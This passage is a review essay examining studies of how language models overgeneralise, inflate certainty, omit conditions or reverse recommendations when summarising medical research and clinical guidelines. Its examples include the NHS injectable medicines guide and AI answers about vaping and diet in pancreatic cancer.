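Subtracting the 20% baseline gives a range from about zero (Claude 2) to 73 percentage points (LLaMA 3.3 70B with the accuracy prompt). These are net figures, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Across all 200 abstracts, Claude 2 broadened 10 conclusions and narrowed 13. By contrast, ChatGPT-4o with the simple prompt broadened 48 of the 100 medical conclusions and narrowed 3.

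Peters and Chin-Yee break these changes down by type for the four older models. With the simple prompt, 6.5 to 26.5% of summaries contained a new generic claim, 5 to 21.5% a new present-tense claim, and only 1.5 to 3% a new recommendation. As the counts below show, all four models turned recommendations into descriptions more often than they turned descriptions into recommendations.

| Model (200 abstracts each) | Recommendations added | Recommendations removed |
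|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5 | 7 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 2 | 6 | 9 |

These models therefore rarely turned findings into advice. The breakdown does not cover the six newer models, which include those that overgeneralised most.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, written by experts for clinicians. The experts' summaries were not significantly more generalised than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

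Odds are the share of texts with a generalised conclusion divided by the share without one, so an odds ratio of nearly five does not mean that the models overgeneralised nearly five times as often, although the paper's abstract puts it that way. On abstracts, LLaMA 3.3 70B had an odds ratio of 39, but its rate of generalised conclusions was 89%, about four and a half times the baseline of 20%. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) repeats "nearly five times more likely" without mentioning odds.

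The odds ratio of 4.85 also averages over very different models. The ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo through the API and about 29 for DeepSeek. Half of the 600 summaries came from ChatGPT-4, which summarised every article three times, and none came from Claude. *Journal Watch* is also a demanding standard. The models might have looked better against university press releases, a third of which overstated causal claims in Sumner and colleagues' first sample.

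### Temperature and instructions

The temperature setting controls how often a model picks something other than the most probable next token. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7, so Peters and Chin-Yee suggest using 0 when the stakes are high.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, found the opposite for a related error. They asked models to rewrite scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports, then compared how certain each version sounded. At temperature 0, the models changed the certainty more often, usually making the text sound more certain. The study used newer models and mainly single sentences, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other, but a low temperature does not reliably prevent such errors.

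Prompting models to be accurate nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Of the six models that received this prompt, five did worse and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. A prompt to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference.

Peters and Chin-Yee compare the backfiring to the way people who try not to think of a pink elephant end up thinking of one, though they have not tested this explanation. A more mundane possibility is that the prompt produced longer summaries, and each extra sentence could contain a generic claim.

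More specific instructions seem to work better. When Belem and colleagues told models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original's certainty, the share of news-style rewrites that changed the certainty fell from 64% to 42%. The instruction about certainty mostly evened out the errors, so models understated certainty about as often as they overstated it.

Singha Roy and colleagues studied agents that search the web and write reports with citations. They tested two models with an instruction to match each claim to the strength and scope of the evidence, with the full text of the sources, and with both. The figures below are the shares of conclusions that were materially stronger or broader than the sources supported.

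| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original web search | 29% | 61% |
| With instructions | 26% | 44% |
| With full sources | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

In the original reports, Luna had opened only 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 only 2%. Both worked mostly from search excerpts. An instruction to respect a study's limits cannot do much if those limits are missing from the model's input. Pasting a whole guideline into a chatbot avoids that problem, so explicit instructions about strength and scope are probably worth adding in that case.

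### Whether newer models do worse

In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Peters says that newer models such as ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek did worse overall than older ones. The comparison is not quite fair because the older models in the table ran through an API at a temperature of 0.7, while five of the six newer ones ran on public websites. On those sites, the company chooses the temperature and can add instructions that users don't see.

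Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between summaries from the websites and those generated at a temperature of 0.7, but that does not show that the two are equivalent. Their data on full articles suggest that how a model is accessed may matter. Compared with the experts' summaries, GPT-4 Turbo had an odds ratio of about 2.1 through the API, and 3.5, 3.2 and 6.5 in three runs on the ChatGPT website, which used the same model.

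The cleanest comparison is between the two LLaMA models, because both ran through an API at a temperature of 0.7. The generalised share rose from 51% to 89%, which supports the claim for that family. ChatGPT-4o also did worse on full articles than ChatGPT-4, with an odds ratio of about 17, and both ran on the website. But ChatGPT-4.5, which is newer still, did better on abstracts than ChatGPT-4o and even GPT-4 Turbo. Peters and Chin-Yee note that it was a preview and suspect that finished models have had more training to give answers people find helpful. They did not test this explanation, and a single exception is weak evidence.

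Claude's record is also less reassuring than Peters and Chin-Yee's recommendation of it suggests. They recommend it because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, but the share that were generalised rose from 19% to 31% to 40% over three versions. The last figure is almost the same as the 41% for ChatGPT-4.5, whose summaries did differ significantly.

Developers have since replaced all ten models. This is a common problem. In *Frontier Lag*, an audit of 18,574 papers that evaluate language models, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found that the median paper tested models well behind the best available at the time, and that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Peters and Chin-Yee name their models and settings, but applying their percentages to the chatbots of late 2026 would also be an overgeneralisation.

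### Evidence from the models of 2026

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the three-shift test on models released in 2026. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, tried the original prompts with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not reliably see the shifts. Grawitch notes that this was an informal check on a single paper.

The two 2026 studies already mentioned come closest. In Belem and colleagues' main experiments, five models changed the certainty of 37.5 to 75% of the scientific findings they rewrote. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, although two of them raised and lowered it about equally often on scientific text.

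Larger models were not consistently better. When the models rewrote findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 56% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70%, and GPT-5.4 in 46%, though GPT-5.4 lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it. Journalists' stories about the same findings changed the certainty in 24% of cases, but the journalists had not been asked simply to rewrite a sentence. Another language model made all these judgements, and it matched the average human rater better than a typical individual rater did.

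Singha Roy and colleagues examined breadth as well as certainty when they scored the conclusions of seven research systems against all the documents each report cited. Every system materially overstated at least 22% of its conclusions on every set of questions. Claude Opus 5.5 overstated 45 to 54%, and Gemini Deep Research overstated 85 to 93%. In one recurring pattern, which the researchers call "scope expansion", a system presents a result from one experimental setting as a general truth. This closely resembles the shift to a generic.

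These figures may be somewhat high, because a human annotator confirmed only 62% of the conclusions that the automatic judge flagged. The reports also combined many sources, which is harder than summarising one. Overstatement probably persists, given the two studies, but they don't show how often current models broaden the conclusion of a single paper.

### Whether a broader sentence is a mistake

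Grawitch's main objection is that Peters and Chin-Yee treat every departure from the abstract's scope as an error, so they detect changes in wording but cannot separate exaggeration from reasonable inference. "Smoking causes lung cancer", for example, is a present-tense generic but not an overgeneralisation. Abstracts are deliberately cautious, authors routinely go further in their discussion sections, and readers expect a summary to do some interpreting.

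Peters and Chin-Yee concede much of this, writing that generics and present-tense claims can be justified and help to make science accessible. But they reply that someone who asks only for a summary wants to know what the text claims. The researchers may have avoided a broader conclusion because they lacked the evidence for it, so a model that adds one is unfaithful to the text even if the conclusion is true. The abstract's caution doesn't fully explain the difference either, because when models summarised full articles, including discussion sections, the odds of a generalised conclusion were still 6.7 times as high as in the articles themselves.

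The objection is weaker for guidance, because the panel has already decided how broadly the evidence applies and its wording records that decision. However, the coding scheme would need changes to work for guidance. A recommendation is already in the present tense and tells people what to do, so even a perfect summary would count as generalised under the scheme. The equivalent error in guidance is to widen the population or the circumstances, for example by changing "adults over 65 without kidney disease" to "older adults".

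In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested whether the wording affects readers. They showed 18 findings from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees, and collected 50 sets of answers each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each finding appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely the finding applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to all people.

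Past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics, and hedged versions scored 0.30 points lower. The same finding therefore seems broader when stated as a generic. This answers part of Grawitch's objection, although the effect is modest.

The type of reader mattered about as much. Compared with laypeople, biomedical researchers rated generics 0.48 points lower and psychologists 0.32 lower, while ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 higher and DeepSeek 0.53 higher. A researcher can thus write a generic that patients will read more broadly than colleagues will.

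Laypeople also interpreted the past-tense versions more broadly than researchers did. This weakens Peters and Chin-Yee's earlier proposal that developers make models summarise studies in the past tense.

The models' high ratings may be correct. Far more than one study supports one of the findings, that statins reduce the risk of major cardiovascular events, and DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing other research. Ratings are also weak evidence of how a model writes.

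Peters and colleagues asked how best to report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect of a treatment. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment", in 52% of its answers, compared with 6% of the people who made a choice and 4% of DeepSeek's answers. Most people (64%) chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". One of ChatGPT-5's answers included the explanation that hedging "can dilute the message". DeepSeek's answers mostly matched the human choices, so not all models tend to choose bare generics.

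A sensible middle position is that a generic statement is an error only when the source limited its claim and the limit would change what a reader does. Applying that test takes someone who knows the subject, whereas any trained coder can spot tense and missing quantifiers, which is presumably why Peters and Chin-Yee counted those instead.

### When model summaries had fewer errors than clinicians'

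Guthmann, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model versus Clinician Written Summaries of Research Papers*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They compared 24 clinician-written summaries from *American Family Physician* with summaries of the same papers that Microsoft Copilot, running a GPT-4o-class model, wrote in the same style. Two trained raters found errors in 2 of the model's summaries and 9 of the clinicians'. The raters generally preferred the model's summaries, which were similar in length and scored higher on a 13-item quality checklist (12.1 against 10.6).

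The model was much like the ChatGPT-4o that did so badly against *Journal Watch*, so a difference in models is unlikely to explain the contrast. The raters' criteria probably explain more. The clinicians lost points mostly for leaving out background and limitations. A model can list every limitation of a trial in one paragraph and write "Drug D relieves pain in older adults" in the next. A rater checking for completeness and factual errors could pass that summary, while Peters and Chin-Yee would code it as generalised.

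The instructions also differed. Guthmann and colleagues gave the model a standardised prompt modelled on the clinicians' format, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee used a version of their simple prompt for full articles. The human summaries used for comparison differed too. The *Journal Watch* experts kept close to the scope of the articles, while more than a third of the clinicians' summaries contained an error. Guthmann and colleagues tested one model on only 24 papers, so their result may not hold elsewhere, but it does not conflict with the evidence on breadth. Coding the same 24 pairs for the three shifts would show whether the more complete summaries were also the broader ones.

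## Conditions, warnings and uncertainty left out of rewritten guidance

Any summary of a guideline leaves out most of the document, and most of those omissions do no harm. An omission matters if a reader who had only the summary and followed it exactly would act against the source in some case the source covers.

### Trying the test on drug D

A summary of the drug D recommendation can safely drop the names of the trials behind it, because no doctor would treat a patient differently without them. The exception allows the drug after specialist review if first-line treatment has failed. If a summary drops only the words "after specialist review", a family doctor may prescribe the drug without consulting a specialist, which goes against the source.

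When a summary omits the whole exception, a doctor who relies on it also seems to act against the source, though this case is less clear. The panel wrote only that the drug "may be considered", so the doctor breaks no instruction, but does rule out an option the panel deliberately left open.

The test does not catch a summary that drops "without kidney disease". The panel gave no advice about people with kidney disease, so a doctor who withholds the drug from them does not contradict the panel. The test also misses a summary of WHO's advice on sweeteners that leaves out the exclusion of people with diabetes. Catching these cases also requires asking whether the summary would lead a reader to believe that the panel had advised on a group it left out.

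*When Rubrics Fail* (2026), which examines how people evaluate medical AI, includes a more realistic example. An answer about the diabetes drug empagliflozin endorses the drug and gives "sick day rules" for periods of illness. An edited version keeps the endorsement but deletes the rules. A patient who keeps taking the drug through a vomiting illness risks ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The edit failed a quality check for test items because its closing line still mentioned the rules, a clue that real omissions often don't leave.

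### What GPT-4 changed in a guide for nurses

In *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) tested a model on the Injectable Medicines Guide of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Nurses are the main users of this online guide, which explains how to prepare and give injections. Its wording affects safety. In an earlier study they cite, revising guidelines after testing them with users led to a 2.5-fold increase in error-free intravenous doses.

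Jones and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to rewrite 20 of the guidelines more clearly without changing their content. Three intensive care pharmacists then compared the two versions of 153 subsections, without knowing which was the original, and noted any clinically relevant differences.

| Type of change | Subsections where at least one pharmacist found it | Subsections where all three found it |
|---|---|---|
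| Omission | 30 (20%) | 8 |
| Addition | 7 (5%) | 0 |
| Changed meaning | 18 (12%) | 0 |

In one case "hypotension" became "hypertension", so a warning about low blood pressure became one about high blood pressure. In another, "mg/mL" became "mg", which turned a concentration into an amount. Some rewrites left out the contents of a whole subsection, such as the one on extravasation (the leaking of a drug out of the vein into nearby tissue), and others left out the details for one of several doses. The pharmacists also noticed subtler changes in wording that weakened a safety warning or made a possible side effect seem probable.

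In 36 of the 55 cases, only one pharmacist spotted the problem. Some of these were probably matters of opinion, but others may be easy to miss, and a busy hospital would not normally have three specialists check every paragraph.

These problems barely showed in an automatic comparison. Jones and colleagues calculated BERT scores, which use a language model's numerical representations of words to match each word in one text with the most similar word in the other. The scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.96, where 1 means the texts match completely. In earlier research, two professional translations of the same sentences averaged about 0.82. Because the score averages over many words, one wrong word or missing warning hardly changes it. The guideline for amiodarone, a heart drug, was among those where pharmacists found the most problems, yet it scored 0.95, higher than the 0.92 for levetiracetam,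 an epilepsy drug whose guideline no pharmacist found anything wrong with.

The prompts had also told GPT-4 to keep its similarity score above 0.9. Jones and colleagues knew the model could not calculate this score, but they hoped the instruction would discourage large changes. Three guidelines still scored 0.88.

The researchers caused some of the omissions themselves. They had misread earlier recommendations and instructed GPT-4 to remove the size of infusion bags. Six of the pharmacists' 12 comments about omissions in the dilution subsections concerned bag volume. The study also has no human benchmark for content, because the pharmacists did not check for omissions in the versions of the same 20 guidelines that NHS editors had revised by hand. Nobody knows whether the editors did better than 20%.

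The gain in readability was small. By one standard formula, the estimated years of education a reader needs fell on average from 12.3 to 12.0 with GPT-4 and to 11.8 with the human editors. The pharmacists found GPT-4's version easier to understand in 26 of 60 ratings and the original easier in 11, though they remarked that GPT-4 had sometimes made the text easier by leaving things out.

### The reply, and tests of newer models

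In their commentary *Beyond GPT-4*, Nelson and Wright (2026) praised the study's design but pointed out that GPT-4 dates from March 2023, "an extraordinarily long time ago" in this field. They also objected to using a single model both to edit the text and to guard against errors. A newer system could have one model edit and another look for missing content, while ordinary software checks drug names, units and section headings.

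These are reasonable suggestions, and a simple check on units would have caught the lost "/mL". Jones and colleagues also recommend programmed checks. But Nelson and Wright report no test of their own. They support the claim that newer models check errors better by citing OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 and a news story about benchmark records, neither of which concerns guidelines. They also note that the injectable medicines guide suits a model fairly well, because its instructions are procedural and have clear right answers. Guidelines on managing a disease should be harder, because they involve mixed evidence and expert judgement.

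Using a second model to check a summary helps only if that model looks for missing text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a model that judged the faithfulness of AI-written clinical notes in a working product. Its developers had told it that missing information was not an error and must not be flagged. They later tried one prompt without this instruction and another that asked the model to flag clinically significant omissions.

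The best evidence on newer models comes from Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. They collected 1,709 changes between successive editions of clinical guidelines. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the new edition, and each model produced an updated recommendation. Another model, GPT-5, judged whether the updated recommendation reflected the change, was clinically correct and included everything the revision required. Four of the 14 models are shown here.

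| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 91% | 80% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94% | 84% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97% | 89% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 92% | 78% |

The strongest model nearly always detected that the advice had changed, but more than a fifth of its answers were incomplete or wrong in some detail. Zeng and colleagues analysed the errors of the smallest Qwen model most closely. Common errors included minor omissions, missing critical qualifiers, the wrong strength or certainty, and the wrong population. Longer recommendations were harder to convey in full, which fits the idea that each extra condition is another detail that can be omitted.

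Many of these omissions were tolerable. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers from a sample chosen to contain many problems. They judged 144 incomplete, of which 61 were clinically incorrect and 83 were still acceptable. Counting every incomplete answer as a clinical error would more than double the apparent error rate in that sample.

Updating a recommendation is a different task from rewriting a guideline, so these percentages can't be compared with those for GPT-4. But they suggest that Nelson and Wright are right about progress and that the problem remains.

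Copying recommendations may be safer than rewording them. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Extracting Clinical Recommendations from Practice Guidelines* (2026), a preliminary study of four models, reports accuracy above 90% for the best two, DeepSeek and Grok. But even an exact copy of a recommendation leaves out any exclusion that appears elsewhere in the document, as with WHO's advice on sweeteners.

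### When models add instead of omit

Omission was the most common problem in the injectable medicines guide, but the pattern can reverse with a different source and task. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce 1,800 summaries of 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. The prompts asked for 150 to 200 words and forbade information from outside the trial's registry record.

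One annotator rated 51 of the summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Unsupported claims had the lowest average rating, 1.55, followed by factual accuracy at 2.29. Coverage of the main outcomes and reporting of safety both rated higher. A registry record is a sparse set of fields, so a model that has to turn it into 200 readable words is likely to fill in background. Williams gives the example of a sentence on how a drug works that has no basis in the record. Such an addition is unfaithful, but it would seldom change what a reader does.

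The score of 1.55 does not measure the share of generated content that was unsupported, although NeuronFeed, a news site, reported it as meaning that nearly half was. The score does imply that at least 23 of the 51 summaries received the lowest rating and at most 14 the highest. Unsupported claims were therefore common in this small sample, at least in one annotator's judgment, but the study gives no figure for how much of the text was unsupported.

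### When "suggest" becomes "recommend"

A recommendation's strength and the certainty of its evidence are labelled separately, and a summary can omit one while keeping the other. "The guideline recommends against routine use of drug D, based on low-certainty evidence" keeps the certainty but omits the strength. Strength is easy to lose because so little text conveys it. The *S3 Guideline for the treatment of psoriasis vulgaris, adapted from EuroGuiDerm* pairs the verb with upward arrows, two for a strong recommendation in favour of a treatment and one for a weak one. If the arrows disappear when someone pastes the text into a chatbot, only the verb is left to show the strength.

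*Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* comes closest to measuring this loss. The researchers took 59 guideline statements on bowel cancer and polyps, wrote a short patient case for each and asked GPT-5.2 for the most appropriate management under current guidelines. Three specialists judged whether the advice agreed with the guideline and whether its wording matched the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence. Using "should" or "must" for a weak recommendation counted as a failure.

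| Guideline statements | Advice agreed with the guideline | Wording suited the strength and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong recommendations (44) | 91% | 86% |
| Weak recommendations (15) | 93% | 33% |
| High- or moderate-quality evidence (41) | 93% | 90% |
| Low-quality evidence (18) | 89% | 44% |

The model thus gave the right advice about equally often for strong and weak recommendations but worded most of the weak ones too firmly. A study that checked only for agreement with the guidelines would have missed this. (The published counts for wording are off by one when added up, which makes no real difference.)

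When the researchers added a sentence telling the model to consider the strength of a recommendation and its evidence, and to word its answer accordingly, the share of answers with suitable wording rose from 75% to 95%. This suggests that the model could often identify the weaker recommendations but didn't reflect this in its wording unless asked. The original question may also have encouraged firmness, since asking for "the most appropriate" course invites a single definite answer.

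The model answered questions about patients rather than summarising a document it was given, so the rate for summaries could be lower. The specialists also gave one combined rating for strength and evidence, so it is unclear which of the two the answers misrepresented.

Results from Zeng and colleagues suggest that a model can miss a change in the strength of a recommendation even when it has the text. Qwen3-4B included outdated content in 10.7% of answers when the new edition had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation, compared with 3.0% when it had added a new recommendation. After adjustment for other differences, such as length, the odds of outdated content were more than four times as high for changes in strength or certainty. A small model may overlook a change from "recommend" to "suggest" because the rest of the sentence stays the same. Telling the model to prioritize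 the revised evidence reduced outdated content overall from 5.9% to 4.3%, but did not significantly increase the share of complete answers.

### When low certainty goes unmentioned

The summary "The guideline suggests not using drug D routinely" conveys the strength of the recommendation but omits the certainty of the evidence. The harm from this kind of omission is less direct. A doctor who gives antibiotics quickly for sepsis does what the panel wanted even if the summary omits that the evidence is weak, so by the test at the start of this section, the omission is harmless for that doctor. It matters more for conditional advice, because a patient deciding about drug D would reasonably want to know that the estimates of benefit and harm may be far off. It also matters to anyone deciding whether a new trial should change local practice.

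A reader who suspects that a grade for the strength of evidence is missing might ask a model to supply it. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 openly available models of up to 70 billion parameters to grade the evidence behind one-sentence medical claims as high, moderate, low or very low. The typical model was right 22% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A simple statistical classifier using the models' internal activations was right 47% of the time, although it relied largely on the wording of the claims.

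The result is less damning than it sounds because about 96% of the graded claims came from single trials, and their grades depended on how each trial's quality ranked against others in the same database. An expert could hardly guess that ranking from one sentence either. Still, if a summary leaves out how certain a claim is, neither the reader nor a model can reliably work it out from what remains.

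Researchers have run similar tests with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Since 2010, IPCC authors have had common rules for attaching a level of confidence to a statement, from "very low" to "very high", based on the evidence and how far experts agree. *ClimateX* (2023) collected these statements to test whether models can judge the experts' level of confidence. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) used the same collection and found that too much reasoning made the models' judgements worse. Both studies test whether a model can recover a label, which is a different and probably harder task than keeping the words "medium confidence" when summarising a passage that contains them.

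Guidance is often rewritten several times, from guideline to hospital protocol to leaflet, and each version can sound more certain than the last. Belem and colleagues simulated this by having models paraphrase sentences from radiology reports and then paraphrase their own paraphrases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one round and 40% after five. With scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first round. The radiology sentences had about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per word, which may have left more to remove in later rounds. One radiology sentence gave lung disease as a possible explanation for an unusual space on a chest scan, and a small Qwen model's paraphrase gave it as the explanation.

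Models seem to preserve certainty better when they rewrite whole documents than when they rewrite single sentences. When Belem and colleagues had models rewrite complete findings sections from radiology reports, certainty changed in only 2 to 5% of the matched sentences. For academic abstracts, it changed in 15 to 25% of matched claims, and increases outnumbered decreases by at least three to one. Belem and colleagues have not yet fully checked the automatic matching against human judgement, and the comparison does not count warnings that the models left out entirely, because it covers only claims that remain in some form.

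### Caution that the source does not contain

Models also sometimes understate certainty. On single sentences from radiology reports, Llama 3.3 70B lowered the certainty in about 20% of cases and raised it in about 12%. It was the only one of the five models compared that lowered certainty more often than it raised it. GPT-5.4 also leaned toward lowering certainty when it rewrote scientific findings as news. A related mistake among the changes to the injectable medicines guide exaggerated a risk by making a possible side effect seem probable.

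The test for harmful omissions also applies to added caution, even when it looks responsible. Suppose a summary of the advice on sepsis told doctors to "consider" antibiotics because the evidence is limited. A doctor who waited for test results would be acting against a strong recommendation, and the patient could die because of the delay. Similarly, telling all patients on drug D to see a specialist before stopping it would add a condition the panel never set, and some would stay on the drug while they waited for an appointment.

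A model can also reject weak advice altogether. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* tested GPT-4o-mini on recommendations from the American Heart Association. The model was right 94% of the time, and 115 of its 158 errors involved weak recommendations in favour of something. Its precision was 1.00, meaning it made no false positive judgements, so the errors were probably all failures to accept advice that the guideline gave. This older, smaller model seems to have rejected some weak recommendations outright, whereas GPT-5.2 tended to make them too firm.

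Counting cautious words will not show whether a summary expresses more or less doubt than its source. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compared transcripts of Japanese health videos with shortened versions. Summarising removed many of the speakers' conversational hedges and slightly increased the rate of formal ones. A summary can therefore sound more qualified than its source while containing less of the speaker's doubt.

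## Recommendations turned into their opposite

In a polarity reversal, the summary recommends the opposite of what the source recommends, so a careful reader who follows it will do something the panel advised against or avoid something the panel advised. A summary that only drops the uncertainty from a recommendation, or makes it too firm, still gives roughly the right advice.

### What counts as a reversal

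A summary reverses a recommendation if it changes its direction (for, against or withheld) for the same action, people and circumstances. A change from "against" to "for" is the most alarming, but a change from "withheld" to "against" also counts.

A change in strength alone does not reverse a recommendation. Replacing "we suggest" with "we recommend" overstates the advice but keeps its direction. Extending advice to people the panel never considered is not a reversal either. WHO reached no view on sweeteners for people with diabetes, so applying its advice against sweeteners to them is an overgeneralisation. It would be a reversal only if WHO had examined the evidence on diabetes and declined to make a recommendation.

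Spin always favours the treatment, though the degree varies. A reversal replaces a recommendation with its opposite, in either direction, so it counts as spin only when it makes the treatment look better. In the two best-known cases involving AI systems, on vaping and on diet in pancreatic cancer, advice for something became advice against it.

### Five ways to reverse a recommendation

The table gives an invented example of each.

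| Route | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Lost negation | "Do not offer drug E for mild asthma." | "Offer drug E for mild asthma." |
| Insufficient evidence reported as advice against | "We cannot make a recommendation for or against drug E in pregnancy." | "The guideline recommends against drug E in pregnancy." |
| Exception reported as the rule | "Do not use drug E routinely. Consider it if two other drugs have failed." | "The guideline advises doctors to consider drug E." |
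| Two treatments or groups swapped | "Use drug E rather than drug F." | "Use drug F rather than drug E." |
| Superseded advice reported as current | 2018 edition: "Offer drug E." 2025 edition: "Do not offer drug E." | "Current guidance is to offer drug E." |

Losing a negation changes only a word or two. GPT-4's change of "hypotension" to "hypertension" in the injectable medicines guide was just as small. A summary that swaps names still contains all the right ones, so a check for missing content would not catch the error.

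A summary can use only words from the guideline and still report an exception as the rule. A doctor who reads only "consider drug E" may then offer it to patients for whom the panel advised against it. The opposite error is to leave the exception out.

Superseded advice can match a genuine guideline word for word. An accurate summary of a superseded 2018 edition is faithful if it is labelled as such, but not if it is presented as current. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of advice that changed direction. Early evidence suggested that tight control of blood sugar helped critically ill patients, but a later trial found that it increased deaths compared with conventional control.

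There is some direct evidence that models confuse "we do not know" with "no". In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) had GPT-4o mini read the abstracts of Cochrane reviews and label each conclusion "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Two annotators checked 100 of the labels and judged 92 correct. A common error was to mix up "refuted" and "not enough information". Because the model was given the abstracts, these were errors of summarising rather than memory.

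AI models can also turn uncertainty about a treatment into approval of it. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews and asked them 284 questions about treatment effects. The models did worst when the reviewers had judged the effect uncertain, often choosing a firmer answer that looked plausible. Prompting them to consider study design and grade the evidence did not make them more sceptical of weak findings. Combining studies is harder than summarising a finished guideline, so the results do not show how often this tendency would affect summaries.

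### Testing the definition on "not routinely"

The drug D panel advised against routine use but said the drug "may be considered" once first-line treatment has failed. A summary that reads "The guideline advises against drug D" would still match the panel's advice for the typical patient, but it would rule out an option the panel allowed for patients whose first-line treatment has failed.

Some bodies use phrases like "may be considered" as their standard wording for a weak recommendation in favour. If the drug D panel did so, this second change reverses its advice for these patients. If the panel meant only to leave the option open, the summary has omitted an exception without reversing the panel's advice.

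"Drug D is suitable for selected patients" omits the panel's default, so a doctor could select almost anyone. It does not contradict the panel, because the selected patients could be those whose first-line treatment failed. It is best classed as a harmful omission, unless the summary also calls the drug suitable for patients for whom the panel advised against it.

"The guideline does not recommend drug D" is even harder to classify. Most English speakers would take it as advice against the drug, but it is also literally true if the panel made no recommendation. When the panel made none, it makes more sense to judge the sentence by what a typical patient would do after reading it than by its literal truth, so it counts as a reversal.

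A rater therefore has to compare a summary of "not routinely" with the original guidance separately for the typical patient and for the patient covered by the exception, instead of simply marking the summary right or wrong.

### Gemini and the NHS's advice on vaping

In February 2025, the BBC published a test of the AI assistants ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. It gave the assistants access to its site, asked them questions about the news and prompted them to use BBC articles where possible (Owen, 2025). BBC journalists who knew the topics then reviewed the answers. Gemini had written that the NHS warns people against taking up vaping and wants smokers to quit by "other methods".

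The NHS does recommend vaping for quitting smoking. ASH, a British anti-smoking charity, says both the NHS and NICE recommend it. ASH also cites a major systematic review in which people who used nicotine vapes were almost twice as likely to quit as those who used other nicotine replacement products such as patches or gum. A smoker who believed Gemini might therefore avoid one of the more effective aids.

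This is a clear reversal, because the action (vaping to quit) and the people (smokers) are the same in both versions. Gemini may have taken advice not to start vaping, which makes sense for people who don't smoke, and applied it to people who do.

The cause of the error is unclear. Gemini could have misread a BBC article, chosen a poor source that covered only the advice to non-smokers, or answered from memory, since the prompt asked for BBC articles only "where possible". Owen's account includes only one sentence of the answer and none of the articles behind it, so all three explanations remain possible.

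### Google and diet in pancreatic cancer

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the ordinary search results. For an investigation published in January 2026, the *Guardian* ran health searches and showed the resulting summaries to charities and medical experts. One summary told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026) reports that specialists said this was the opposite of standard advice and could increase patients' risk of dying.

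The pancreas makes enzymes that digest fat, so people with pancreatic cancer often absorb food poorly and lose weight. They need calories to stay strong enough for treatment. Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice* reports that Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called the advice "completely incorrect" and said it could make patients less likely to be well enough for treatment.

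Google disputed the investigation. It said many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" but that, as far as it could tell, the summaries linked to well-known, reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. It also said the vast majority of AI Overviews are factual and helpful, and that they are about as accurate as featured snippets, the extracts from web pages that Google shows above other results.

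None of this justifies the advice on fat. A link to a reputable page doesn't show that the page supports the summary, and Search Engine Journal mentions separate research in which many model answers to medical questions were not fully supported by the sources they cited. If the linked pages gave the standard advice, Google's summary reversed it. If they were about healthy eating in general or another disease, the summary could have accurately summarized pages that did not apply to these patients.

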